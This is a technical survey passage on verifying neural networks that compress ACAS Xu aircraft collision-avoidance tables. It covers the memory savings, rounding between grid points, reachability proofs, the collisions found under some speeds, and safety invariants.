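Christensen and colleagues compare the total sizes of their systems with a 4 GiB table, which makes the horizontal system about 860 times smaller and the vertical one 18 times smaller. However, 4 GiB is an estimate for the ACAS Xu table, which has far more states than their systems. A plain list of the correct advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take 2.05 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS. Both lists are smaller than the systems that replace them. The researchers estimate that a more compact storage format would reduce the vertical system to 20 MiB, but the plain list would take 17.4 MiB at half a byte per advisory.

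The comparison with a plain list is fair because these networks do not reproduce the scores. The researchers trained them to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the others, which made the safety net much smaller. But the full system needs scores to average over possible states when the sensors are imprecise, and to combine the threats from several intruders. A designer could instead take a vote among the best advisories for the possible states, but the result may differ. In the earlier example with two equally likely states, averaging the scores favours clear of conflict, whereas a vote can only produce a left or a right turn.

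The experiment therefore shows that the correction method works, but not yet that it saves memory. It is more plausible that the method would save memory at full scale. HorizontalCAS fixes the speeds of both aircraft and covers distances only up to 56,000 ft, while the ACAS Xu standard covers a wide range of speeds and requires head-on surveillance out to about 85,000 ft. The standard also combines turns with climbs and descents, which HorizontalCAS leaves out. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid at full scale would have 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each network in the experiment.

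A sweep of that size is feasible, since it would take 9 to 20 minutes per network at the speed Jia and Rinard achieved. Storage is the harder problem. If the error rate stayed at 0.35%, each network would need about 4.2 million corrections. At 21 bytes each, these would take up 88 MB per network, or 3.5 GB for 40 networks, compared with 48 GB for a plain list of advisories. Packing the corrections more tightly would save space, but a richer set of manoeuvres could raise the error rate.

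A binary decision diagram can reproduce the table exactly without a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* writes each state as a string of 30 bits and builds a diagram that tests one bit at a time. The diagram stores branches that lead to identical decisions only once, which saves a lot of space because neighbouring states usually share an advisory. The five diagrams, one for each previous advisory, take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each and 11.9 MB together. A plain list of the advisories in just one of the five tables would take about 90 MB. The researchers checked the compiled program against every table entry and found no differences. Like the networks of Christensen and colleagues, the diagrams store no scores, so they handle only one intruder at a time.

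### What rounding does between grid points

Aircraft rarely occupy grid points exactly, so the guarantee from a sweep depends on the rounding step. A one-dimensional example shows what that step does. Suppose that only the range varies, that the grid has points at 9,000, 11,000 and 13,000 ft, as HorizontalCAS does, and that the lowest score wins. The scores are invented:

| Range | Clear of conflict | Weak right | Table's advisory |
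|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ft | 8 | 2 | weak right |
| 11,000 ft | 5 | 4 | weak right |
| 13,000 ft | 1 | 6 | clear of conflict |

The advisory changes somewhere between 11,000 and 13,000 ft, and exactly where depends on how the system reads the table. If it interpolates linearly between the scores, the two advisories tie at 11,333 ft. If it uses the nearest grid point, the advisory changes at the midpoint, 12,000 ft. Suppose a network has learned to approximate these scores, and its own scores tie at 11,500 ft.

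If we round the range before it reaches the network, every range between 10,000 and 12,000 ft becomes 11,000 ft, and the network gives weak right throughout this cell. Every range between 12,000 and 14,000 ft becomes 13,000 ft, and the network gives clear of conflict. The advisory now changes at 12,000 ft instead of 11,500 ft, as it does in the nearest-point table. The network's own boundary no longer matters, provided that the network is correct at both grid points.

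If the network is wrong at a grid point, rounding spreads the error over the whole cell. Suppose the network's scores tie at 10,900 ft instead. Without rounding, it disagrees with the nearest-point table over 1,100 ft, from 10,900 to 12,000 ft. With rounding, it advises "clear of conflict" throughout the cell and disagrees over all 2,000 ft. One stored correction for 11,000 ft then repairs the entire cell, so a finite safety net can correct a continuous range of states.

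Rounding similarly moves the places where robustness fails without removing them. At a range of 11,400 ft, the unrounded network with its tie at 11,500 ft keeps its advisory for changes of less than 100 ft, and rounding raises this margin to 600 ft. At 11,990 ft, rounding reduces the margin from 490 ft to 10 ft. Rounding also makes the scores less robust, because they jump at every cell edge, even where the advisory stays the same. At 10,000 ft, for example, the table's score for clear of conflict falls from 8 to 5, so no distance δ is small enough to keep the change below 3 there.

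With several inputs, the cells are boxes centred on grid points, and a slanted decision boundary becomes a staircase. To check local robustness, a program only has to list the cells that the region touches and compare their advisories.

The program must include cells that overlap the region even if their centres lie outside it. Property 9, which Jia and Rinard tested, covers bearings down to −0.4 radians (−22.9°). The grid has bearings of −18° and −27°, so states with bearings between −22.5° and −22.9° round to −27°, which is outside the region. Jia and Rinard checked the 60 grid points inside the region, but their own definition includes every point that a state in the region rounds to, which gives 90. The full sweep already provides the outputs for the missing points, so the omission is easy to repair.

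### Whether the generalisation gap is zero

Christensen and colleagues state that exhaustive checking makes the generalisation gap zero by construction. On the grid, their combined system achieves the stronger result of zero expected error, however often each point occurs in flight, because it makes no error at any grid point. With the rounding step, this result applies to every measured state within the grid's limits, if correctness is judged against the table's entry at the nearest grid point.

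The result does not apply if the network is compared with an interpolated table, and Christensen and colleagues describe the original tables as interpolated. The horizontal ACAS Xu table of Julian and colleagues uses the nearest grid point instead, so rounding inputs to the same grid would reproduce its behaviour exactly.

When a table is interpolated, the two readings differ between grid points. In the example, an approaching intruder triggers the turn at 12,000 ft with rounding and at 11,333 ft with interpolation. When two HorizontalCAS aircraft close head-on at 400 ft/s, rounding therefore starts the turn 1.7 seconds earlier. With other scores, rounding could start it up to 2.5 seconds later than interpolation. The grid spacing ranges from 25 ft near a collision to 8,000 ft between the last two points at long range.

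Rounding is also an approximation, because the underlying decision problem has its own best advisory for every continuous state. A network that matches the table exactly can still differ from the solution to that problem. The box method of Damour and colleagues avoids rounding for boxes that pass, because its proof covers all the states between the corners, but the computation it needs grows quickly as inputs are added. The sweep is fast but guarantees agreement only with the rounded table.

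### Star sets

*Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) concerns closed-loop encounters, in which the network steers an aircraft over time. So does the team's later *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. Neither proves that the network agrees with the table, despite the first paper's title and its description by Christensen and colleagues, who cite it as using star sets to verify that compression preserves the table's advisories.

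Star sets could nevertheless supply such a proof. As Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues define it in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, a star set contains all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where the numbers α satisfy a list of linear constraints.

For a box between grid points, *c* is the centre, each *v* points along one input, and each α lies between −1 and 1. A layer's weights change *c* and the *v*'s but not the constraints on the α's. Each ReLU that can be either on or off splits the star in two and adds one constraint to each part. At the output, linear programming determines whether any permitted values of the α's give a particular advisory the lowest score. NN(l) is the set of advisories for which this is possible, so a verifier can compare it with LUT(l) as Damour and colleagues do. Unlike DeepPoly's bounds, this calculation is exact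 apart from floating-point error, but the number of stars can grow with every split.

### Inheriting the table's faults

A network that agrees perfectly with the table also reproduces its mistakes. The decision diagrams are exact copies of the table, so checking them against the *Reluplex* properties also checks the table. Property 7 forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, and the table violates it when the previous advisory was weak left or weak right. Property 5 requires strong right for a near intruder approaching from the left, and the table violates it when the previous advisory was weak right or strong right. The decision-diagram study also lists violations of properties 1 and 2, but these concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the check must have used different versions of these properties.

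These violations are weak evidence of danger, because properties 5 and 7 were written for cases where the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the table obeys both in those cases. The counterexample from 2026 showed that the prototype network breaks property 7 even there. Forcing the network to agree with the table would remove this fault, unless the two studies' tables differ there.

In other states, forcing agreement would do harm. Julian and colleagues show two simulated encounters in which the table's advisories led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and the network's did not. In one, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table, and in the other it advised a turn in the opposite direction. A system that rounded its inputs and corrected every disagreement to match the table would have had an NMAC in both encounters.

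## Proving that the aircraft do not collide

Closed-loop safety is a claim about whole encounters, under stated rules for how both aircraft move. Write X₀ for the permitted starting states, Reach(X₀) for the reachable set (every state the encounter can enter from them), and U for the unsafe states, which are the NMACs. The claim is

Reach(X₀) ∩ U = ∅,

which means that the two sets have no state in common. Agreement with the lookup table plays no part in it.

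### What the claim has to specify

A rule about a single run of the network needs only an input region and a list of permitted outputs. A closed-loop claim also depends on:

- **Aircraft motion.** Bak and Tran, for example, assume constant speeds and a strong turn of exactly 3 degrees per second.
- **Repeated decisions.** One encounter in their study contains 158 advisories in a row.
- **Switching between networks.** Another of their encounters uses ten of the 45 prototype networks, as τ falls from 75 seconds to zero and the previous advisory changes.
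- **The intruder's behaviour.** An intruder that is faster than the ownship and keeps turning towards it can force a collision whatever the network advises, so the claim must limit what the intruder may do.
- **Pilot delay.** The ownship may still be following an advisory from several seconds ago.
- **Sensor error.** The network receives a measured state, which may differ from the true one.

A proof that assumes favourable conditions, such as no delays or errors, covers only encounters that meet those conditions. A collision found under the same assumptions is stronger evidence, because it can still occur when delays and errors are allowed.

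### Forward reachability with cells

The method of Julian and Kochenderfer follows encounters forward in time from the starting states. There are infinitely many encounters, so the method divides the space of encounter states into small boxes, called cells, and treats all the states in a cell together. For HorizontalCAS it works as follows:

1. For every cell *c* and every network, a verifier finds A(c), the set of advisories that the network gives somewhere in the cell.
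2. The first reachable set, R₀, contains all cells at the largest value of τ, which is 80 seconds.
3. For each reachable cell and each advisory *a* in A(c), the program calculates a region M(c, a) that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Every cell that M(c, a) touches joins the next reachable set. The cells at the edge of the sensor range join it too, because a new intruder may appear there at any time.
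5. The program lowers τ by one second and repeats steps 3 and 4. It stops if an NMAC cell becomes reachable or if the reachable set stops changing.

If E is the set of cells at the edge of the sensor range, steps 3 and 4 amount to

Rₜ₊₁ = E ∪ {c′ : c′ touches M(c, a) for some c in Rₜ and some a in A(c)}.

The program has to continue after τ reaches zero, because the intruder may then stay at the ownship's altitude. Once two successive sets are identical, all later sets will be too, so the proof covers all future time.

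### Why "not proved" does not mean "unsafe"

The calculated set is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every state the aircraft can reach and some that they cannot. If the network gives an advisory in one corner of a cell, step 1 treats that advisory as possible throughout the cell. Step 3 encloses a curved region in a box, and step 4 replaces that box with whole cells. If the calculated set contains no NMAC, the true reachable set contains none. If it contains one, the NMAC may be real or may result from the over-approximation.

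An invented example shows how the error builds up. Suppose an intruder starts at a range between 700 and 800 ft, closes at 60 ft/s for three seconds, and then turns away. It never comes closer than 520 ft, so there is no NMAC.

| Time | True lowest range | Lowest reachable cell, 100 ft wide | Lowest reachable cell, 20 ft wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 700 ft | 700–800 ft | 700–720 ft |
| 1 s | 640 ft | 600–700 ft | 640–660 ft |
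| 2 s | 580 ft | 500–600 ft | 580–600 ft |
| 3 s | 520 ft | 400–500 ft | 520–540 ft |

With the wide cells, the calculation rounds the range down by 40 ft every second and ends in a cell that counts as an NMAC. The 20 ft cells divide the 60 ft step exactly, so they add no error and the proof succeeds. Smaller cells usually reduce the rounding error, but there are more of them to check.

### The proof for HorizontalCAS

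Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states of HorizontalCAS into 74.1 million cells, smaller near the ownship and larger far away. With 40 networks and five advisories, this required 14.8 billion queries to the verifier ReluVal, which took 227 hours of processor time. They trained the networks on rectangular coordinates because range and bearing would have made the regions in step 3 much too large.

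In the basic model, the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, the intruder never turns, and the ownship turns at exactly the expected rate. The reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds after τ reached zero, and the method proved a separation of 1,046 ft.

Small changes to the assumptions broke the proof. When the researchers allowed slight uncertainty in the turn rates, an NMAC became reachable. They recalculated the table with a smaller penalty for alerting and trained new networks on it. These networks alerted more often, and the proof held with every turn rate uncertain by 0.2 degrees per second. The original proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because the over-approximation brought the intruder closer every second.

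The method can also show how much warning the ownship needs. The researchers removed intruders from the starting set if an ownship flying straight on would come within 2,000 ft of them too soon. The proof succeeded when the minimum time was 24 seconds and failed when it was 20 seconds.

### The small-drone networks and their table

Irfan and colleagues applied the method to the ACAS sXu prototype, with the ownship at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s. A first grid of 6.86 million cells was inconclusive. They then divided the horizontal positions more finely, which gave 34.6 million cells, and proved that the aircraft are at least 1,000 ft apart when they lose vertical separation. The same analysis of the lookup table, using the advisory of the nearest grid point, proved a minimum distance of only 781 ft.

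They also varied δ, the uncertainty in both aircraft's turn rates. In one set of runs, the intruder could start anywhere in the horizontal plane, with 100 seconds until the aircraft were level. In the other, the aircraft were level from the start and the intruder appeared at the edge of the sensor range. The table shows the separation the method could prove in each case.

| δ (degrees per second) | Any start, network | Any start, table | Level start, network | Level start, table |
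|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ft | 781 ft | 2,601 ft | 2,756 ft |
| 0.1 | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2,545 ft | 1,789 ft |
| 0.2 | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2,438 ft | 1,778 ft |
| 0.3 | – | – | 993 ft | 541 ft |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922 ft | 485 ft |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 ft | 460 ft |

When any start is allowed, the proof for the network fails at 0.2 degrees per second, because 475 ft is less than the required 500 ft. With level starts, the proof still holds at 0.5 degrees per second. Irfan and colleagues suspect that intruders starting above or below the ownship cause more over-approximation, and that a finer grid would help.

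These distances are lower limits on the separation, and the aircraft may stay much further apart. The network's figures may be larger only because its advisories cause less over-approximation, so they don't establish that the network is safer than the table. They do show that replacing the table with the network did not make safety harder to prove, except slightly for level starts with no uncertainty.

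Irfan and colleagues had also found violations of local robustness in every network they tested, so a network can lack local robustness at some points and still keep the aircraft apart, at least at these speeds. However, their turn model is somewhat generous because, like Julian and Kochenderfer, they let a strong turn reach 3.5 degrees per second in the proof, although the advisory's nominal rate is 3.0.

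### Pilot delay and sensor error

To include pilot delay, the program has to store the last few advisories for each reachable cell, because the pilot may be following any of them. Julian and Kochenderfer tried this with VerticalCAS and a delay of up to three seconds, and many NMACs became reachable. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs past the intruder's altitude. The network then reverses its advisory to a climb, which the pilot may again follow too late. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal, and with this rule the system was provably safe.

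They included sensor error in HorizontalCAS by enlarging each cell by 5% of the range before finding its advisories. The verifier then took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. In many of the enlarged cells, both strong left and strong right were possible whatever the previous advisory had been, so the network could alternate between them until an NMAC occurred. The analysis allows any error within the limit at every second, including a series of errors that always favours the wrong turn. Real errors would rarely follow this pattern, but excluding it from the proof would require an assumption about how errors change over time. The researchers suggest penalising reversals more heavily or blocking repeated ones, as they did for VerticalCAS.

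### Separation between the checks

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) criticises earlier work on ACAS Xu for calculating the reachable states only at separate instants, since the aircraft might come too close in between. This makes little difference for HorizontalCAS. Every moment is within half a second of a check, and at a combined speed of 385 ft/s, the range can shrink by at most 193 ft in that time. If the aircraft are at least 1,046 ft apart at every check, they are therefore always at least 853 ft apart. The objection matters more at higher speeds, because the range can shrink further between checks.

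Their own method encloses the aircraft's path throughout each second, in ten short steps. They applied it to the ACAS Xu prototype with level aircraft, an ownship speed of 700 ft/s and an intruder speed of 600 ft/s. The intruder first appears at a range of 8,000 ft. They divided its possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells. If they could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight parts, then split any part still unproven once more in the same way. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was lowest, at around 75%, for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right.

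At least some of the other 9.7% are true failures that no network could prevent. In this model, the first advisory takes effect after one second, when aircraft approaching exactly head-on are 6,700 ft apart and about five seconds from passing each other. By the turning formulas given earlier, even an immediate strong turn leaves a closest approach of about 485 ft, which is an NMAC. The cause is the short detection range, which is less than a seventh of the longest range the prototype accepts.

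### Backward reachability with rounded states

Bak and Tran start from the NMACs and work backwards. They calculate which states could have led to an NMAC one second earlier, then which could have led to those, and so on. If this search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active, then an encounter can begin there and end in an NMAC. If every branch of the search ends before that, no such encounter exists. The steps are:

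1. Divide the unsafe states into pieces by relative position, heading and speeds, by the last advisory, and by whether the aircraft were level throughout or approached each other in altitude. The first attempt used divisions of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, which gave 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. If the last advisory was strong right, for example, undo one second of a strong right turn.
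3. Round the states in this earlier set to a grid, and run the network on each rounded state. Keep only the parts of the set where the network gives strong right, because other advisories would have led elsewhere. Do this for all five possible previous advisories, each of which selects a different network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every part that remains.

Step 2 is exact because the researchers describe each aircraft by its position and its velocity in two directions. One second of a fixed turn then multiplies these numbers by a fixed matrix, and the inverse matrix undoes the turn. Step 3 needs no verifier, for the same reason that Jia and Rinard's sweep needs none, and the proof likewise applies to a system that rounds its inputs.

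To find collisions in the original system, the program takes a starting state from the search and simulates the encounter without rounding. If the simulation ends in an NMAC, the collision is real. If not, the program halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process must end with either a proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one, although in theory it could require very fine rounding.

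### Collisions under ideal assumptions

The search usually found a real collision in the original prototype in less than a minute. It assumed the same ideal conditions as the earlier head-on example, including perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. The table shows the four encounters that the researchers describe in detail.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | τ at the start | Range at the end |
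|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 0 s | 309 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 0 s | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | 499 ft |
| Bearing jump | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 0 s | 471 ft |

In the crossing encounter, the network outputs a right-turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the aircraft still collide 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. But the ownship flies more than 7,000 ft in those 56 seconds, which should be enough to get 500 ft away from the intruder's straight path, so the choice of turns seems a more likely cause than too little warning.

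The tail chase is more worrying because the system causes a collision that would not have happened without it. The intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from its path. The starting state in the paper implies that the aircraft would pass about 4,250 ft apart if neither turned. Instead, the network advises right turns that swing the ownship through almost 90 degrees and back into the intruder's path. Developers usually judge a system by comparing the total number of NMACs with and without it, so a system can do well while causing some collisions of its own.

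In the fourth encounter, the ownship has been in a weak left turn for 86 seconds when the intruder crosses directly behind it. The bearing changes by only 1.3°, from −179.3° to 179.4°, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. The network switches from weak left to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are 471 ft apart. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. An ordinary local robustness test would miss this fault, because a box around −179.3° stops at −180° and excludes the states on the other side. Networks that take rectangular coordinates, such as those in the two forward proofs, avoid this jump in the intruder's position.

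The encounter with the fast ownship crosses the NMAC threshold by less than 2 ft. It occurs only because the aircraft start at different altitudes. At that ownship speed, the rounded system was safe when the aircraft were level throughout.

### Proofs for some speeds and collisions at others

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The intruder could still fly at any speed up to 1,200 ft/s. With rounding steps of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5°, the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that no NMAC is reachable. The proof covers only the rounded system, so it would apply directly to an aircraft that rounded its state in the same way before each run.

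This proof also checks for NMACs only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,400 ft/s, the aircraft spend at most 0.42 seconds within 500 ft of each other, so a whole NMAC can occur between two checks. With a slightly different starting range, the same NMAC would usually coincide with a check and the search would find it, but this is not guaranteed. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets would extend their method to continuous time.

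The collisions don't contradict the earlier proofs, because the claims cover different networks and speeds.

| Study | System | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | 200 ft/s | 185 ft/s | proved |
| Irfan and colleagues | ACAS sXu prototype | 186 ft/s | 142 ft/s | proved |
| Clavière and colleagues | ACAS Xu prototype, level aircraft | 700 ft/s | 600 ft/s | proved for 90.3% of starts |
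| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype | 100–1,200 ft/s | 0–1,200 ft/s | collisions found |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype, rounded | 1,000–1,200 ft/s | 0–1,200 ft/s | proved |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype, rounded | 200 ft/s | 185 ft/s | proved |

In the last row, which is the most direct comparison, Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the values Julian and Kochenderfer had used, and their program proved the rounded prototype safe in 60.6 seconds. The ownship is faster than the intruder in both forward proofs, whereas the intruder is faster in all four collisions above, by a factor of 1.2 to 10. A proof at one pair of speeds is therefore weak evidence of safety at other speeds, and the prototype's input ranges include many speeds at which it fails.

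### Simulation compared with proof

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds these collisions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with level aircraft, and another 100 batches with aircraft that started at different altitudes. They used the same assumptions as in the search and drew the starting states uniformly from the whole operating range.

With level aircraft, a batch of 1.5 million simulations contained 17.07 unsafe encounters on average, or about 11 in a million. With different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million. At that rate, a batch has a 93% chance of finding no collision. Both averages depend on the uniform choice of starting states, so they are not collision rates for real traffic.

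The unsafe encounters with level aircraft had a mean ownship speed of 133 ft/s and a mean intruder speed of 998 ft/s. One sentence in the paper has these the wrong way round, with a slow intruder and a fast ownship, but the recorded speeds are clear. Simulation also missed the more extreme cases that the backward search found:

| | Most extreme in 150 million simulations | Found by backward search |
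|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, level aircraft | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, level aircraft | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, different altitudes | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

The search shows that the system is not always safe when the ownship flies faster than 500 ft/s, although a developer who saw only the simulations might conclude that it is. Simulation handles more realistic assumptions better. Adding sensor noise, pilot delay or a turning intruder to a simulation takes almost no extra work, whereas sensor error made the forward proof fail. With realistic traffic, simulation also estimates how often NMACs occur, which neither kind of reachability analysis does.

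In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) measured the effect of a turning intruder by simulating a million encounters between level aircraft for each type of turn, again varying all speeds and starting positions. There were 8 collisions when the intruder flew straight and between 411 and 599 when it held a constant turn, depending on the turn. These counts assume that the paper's rates are percentages. The paper also labels them as collisions per million, but that is inconsistent with a million runs. Most intruders in real traffic turn at some point, so proofs that assume a straight path leave out encounters in which collisions were at least 50 times as common in these simulations.

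### Reachability results in 2025 and 2026

Sheikhi and Bak judged in 2023 that verifying the whole prototype, with all speeds and starting positions, was beyond the tools of the time. They proposed a series of easier problems that vary one or a few quantities at a time, with optional sensor noise, imperfect turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second.

The main public comparison of closed-loop tools still uses a much smaller problem. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a VerticalCAS task in which the ownship starts 129 to 133 ft above the intruder and descends towards it at one of four rates. The ownship must stay more than 100 ft from the intruder vertically for ten seconds. Each rate is tested with two pilot responses to the advisories, a medium acceleration and the least helpful acceleration, giving eight cases. The tool CORA proved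 three cases safe and found violations in the other five, each in less than a fifth of a second.

The five violations are not NMACs, because the task runs from 25 to 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, when they are still far apart horizontally. Four of the five are also unavoidable. They occur at the two fastest descent rates, where even the strongest climb in the model cannot keep the ownship 100 ft above the intruder from every permitted start. The task is useful for testing the tools' speed and accuracy, but it provides almost no evidence about whether VerticalCAS prevents collisions.

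Five tools took part in 2025, and EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) lists four for 2026, with 12 benchmark problems in both years. These are far fewer tools than in the competition for properties of single network runs.

Tighter bounds on single runs of a network could reduce the over-approximation in forward reachability. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) calculated the range of scores that the ACAS Xu networks can produce in the region of property 1. Their ranges were about a quarter as wide as those from α-CROWN, a fast method based on linear bounds. Each bound took an average of 258 seconds to compute, whereas α-CROWN took about three seconds for a whole network. Because the method is so slow, a closed-loop proof could use it for only a tiny share of its cells, such as those where the advisory determines whether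 an NMAC is reachable.

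## When a property of the network carries over to the flight

Neither robustness nor accuracy on new states guarantees by itself that the aircraft stay apart, and a system can be safe without either. Such a guarantee would be convenient because a verifier can often prove or disprove a claim about one run of a network in seconds, whereas direct proofs of closed-loop safety have succeeded only for limited speeds and simplified motion.

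### Four counterexamples

A network can be robust and unsafe. One example is a network that always gives clear of conflict, but a network that uses all five advisories can also be both. Exchanging the left and right outputs of any network leaves every result about its local robustness unchanged, because two states that shared an advisory before the exchange still share one. However, the exchange reverses the direction of every turn advisory. Suppose an intruder is 12,000 ft ahead and 1,500 ft to the left, flying the opposite way on a parallel track, and both aircraft fly at 600 ft/s. If neither aircraft turns, they pass 1,500 ft apart. If the ownship holds a strong right turn, they pass about 3,000 ft apart, but if it holds a strong left turn, they pass only about 100 ft apart. A test of local robustness therefore cannot distinguish a network that avoids intruders from one that turns into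 them. This argument is a derivation, not a published result.

A network can also be safe without being robust. Robustness fails in an exact head-on encounter, where the advisory switches between left and right, but either turn avoids the intruder if the ownship starts it early enough and holds it. The networks of Irfan and colleagues all had robustness violations, but the closed-loop proof still succeeded at the speeds analysed.

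A network can also perform well on average and still be dangerous. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The airship completed a test of 30,000 time steps without a crash. A verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with concrete counterexamples. The test missed the fault because it drew the turbulence uniformly at random, which almost never produces the sequences of gusts that expose it.

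In collision avoidance, the states that matter most can be a small share of the total. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) divides a simplified vertical encounter, in which the intruder tries to intercept the ownship, into 23.2 million cubes. Only about 185,000, or 0.8%, are critical, meaning that the ownship can still be sure of avoiding the intruder, but only if it acts correctly now. A network could therefore choose well in 99.2% of the cubes and fail in every critical one. The small network studied in the paper was provably safe in 21,400 of the critical cubes, and more than 90% of the others contained a counterexample. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios entered a critical cube, so random testing would rarely have checked the network's decisions there.

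The last case is a network that is inaccurate but safe. Suppose the table advises strong right at every second of a head-on encounter and the network advises strong left. The two flights are mirror images, so the closest approach is the same. Every one of the network's advisories still counts as an error, because accuracy measures agreement with the table rather than distance from the intruder.

### Safety by induction

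A network property that does guarantee safety has to refer to how the aircraft move. Let I be a set of encounter states that contains no NMAC, and give each state x in I a list P(x) of permitted advisories. Two conditions are sufficient:

1. From every state x in I, every advisory in P(x) avoids an NMAC until the next decision and leaves the aircraft in I.
2. For every state x in I, the network's advisory N(x) is in P(x).

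If an encounter starts in I, condition 2 ensures that the first advisory is permitted, and condition 1 then keeps the aircraft in I until the second decision. The same reasoning applies at every later decision, so the aircraft never have an NMAC. A set with this property is called an invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

Only condition 2 involves the network, and it concerns a single run. A verifier can check it by searching for a state in I where the network picks an advisory not on the list. The verifier does not need to calculate a reachable set, and the guarantee has no time limit.

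A cruise-control example from Teuber and colleagues shows how such a list works. A car follows another car, and a network sets its acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Write p for the gap, w for the closing speed and B for the strongest braking. The invariant requires a gap above zero that is at least the braking distance:

p ≥ w²/(2B).

Take B = 100, as they do, and suppose that the gap is 50 and the closing speed is 90. The braking distance is 40.5, so the state satisfies the invariant. Keeping the same speed for 0.1 seconds reduces the gap to 41, which is still enough, so this action is permitted. At the next decision it is not permitted, because the gap would fall to 32. Full braking would leave a gap of 32.5 and a closing speed of 80, for which the braking distance is 32. The car can therefore always brake in time, and the network can choose among the permitted actions for comfort or economy.

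One of their cruise-control networks produced unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. The researchers gave it extra training in the faulty regions. The verifier then took 124 seconds to prove it safe for trips of any length, except at very small gaps, where a backup controller would have to brake. Of four closed-loop tools they tried on a small part of the same problem, only one succeeded. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of driving, across 0.009% of the states.

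### Safe regions for vertical advisories

For aircraft, the difficult part is working out the lists. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, did this for VerticalCAS, in which τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. An advisory such as "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" sets a target climb rate u and a minimum acceleration a. If the ownship is climbing at a slower rate v, its height gain after t seconds is

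- v·t + a·t²/2 until it reaches the target rate, and
- u·t − (u − v)²/(2a) from then on.

The advisory is safe if following it keeps the aircraft more than 100 ft apart vertically from the moment they lose horizontal separation. The network does not receive the horizontal closing speed, so the researchers assume the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation.

The following figures apply these formulas to a level ownship and a level intruder. The target rate is 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min) and the acceleration is a quarter of gravity, or about 8 ft/s².

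| τ | Height gained or lost | A climb is safe if the intruder is | A descent is safe if the intruder is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 211 ft | less than 111 ft above | less than 111 ft below |
| 7 s | 136 ft | less than 36 ft above | less than 36 ft below |
| 5.55 s | 100 ft | below | above |
| 5 s | 86 ft | more than 14 ft below | more than 14 ft above |

Both advisories are safe over a wide band of altitudes with ten seconds left, but with five seconds left neither is safe if the intruder is within 14 ft of the ownship's altitude.

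This test is stricter than necessary because the system can change its advisory a second later. Julian and colleagues therefore call an advisory "safeable" if the ownship can follow it for one second, in the least favourable way it allows, and then still avoid the intruder by switching to the strongest available strengthening or reversal. The network must give a safeable advisory whenever one exists. The system will then avoid any intruder that starts in the safeable region.

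Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so the researchers replaced the curved edges of the forbidden regions with straight lines that slightly enlarge the regions. They also cut the regions into slices by climb rate and time. The resulting 42,032 queries took 11 hours. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them, or 9.4%, although the paper gives 9.14%. In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict".

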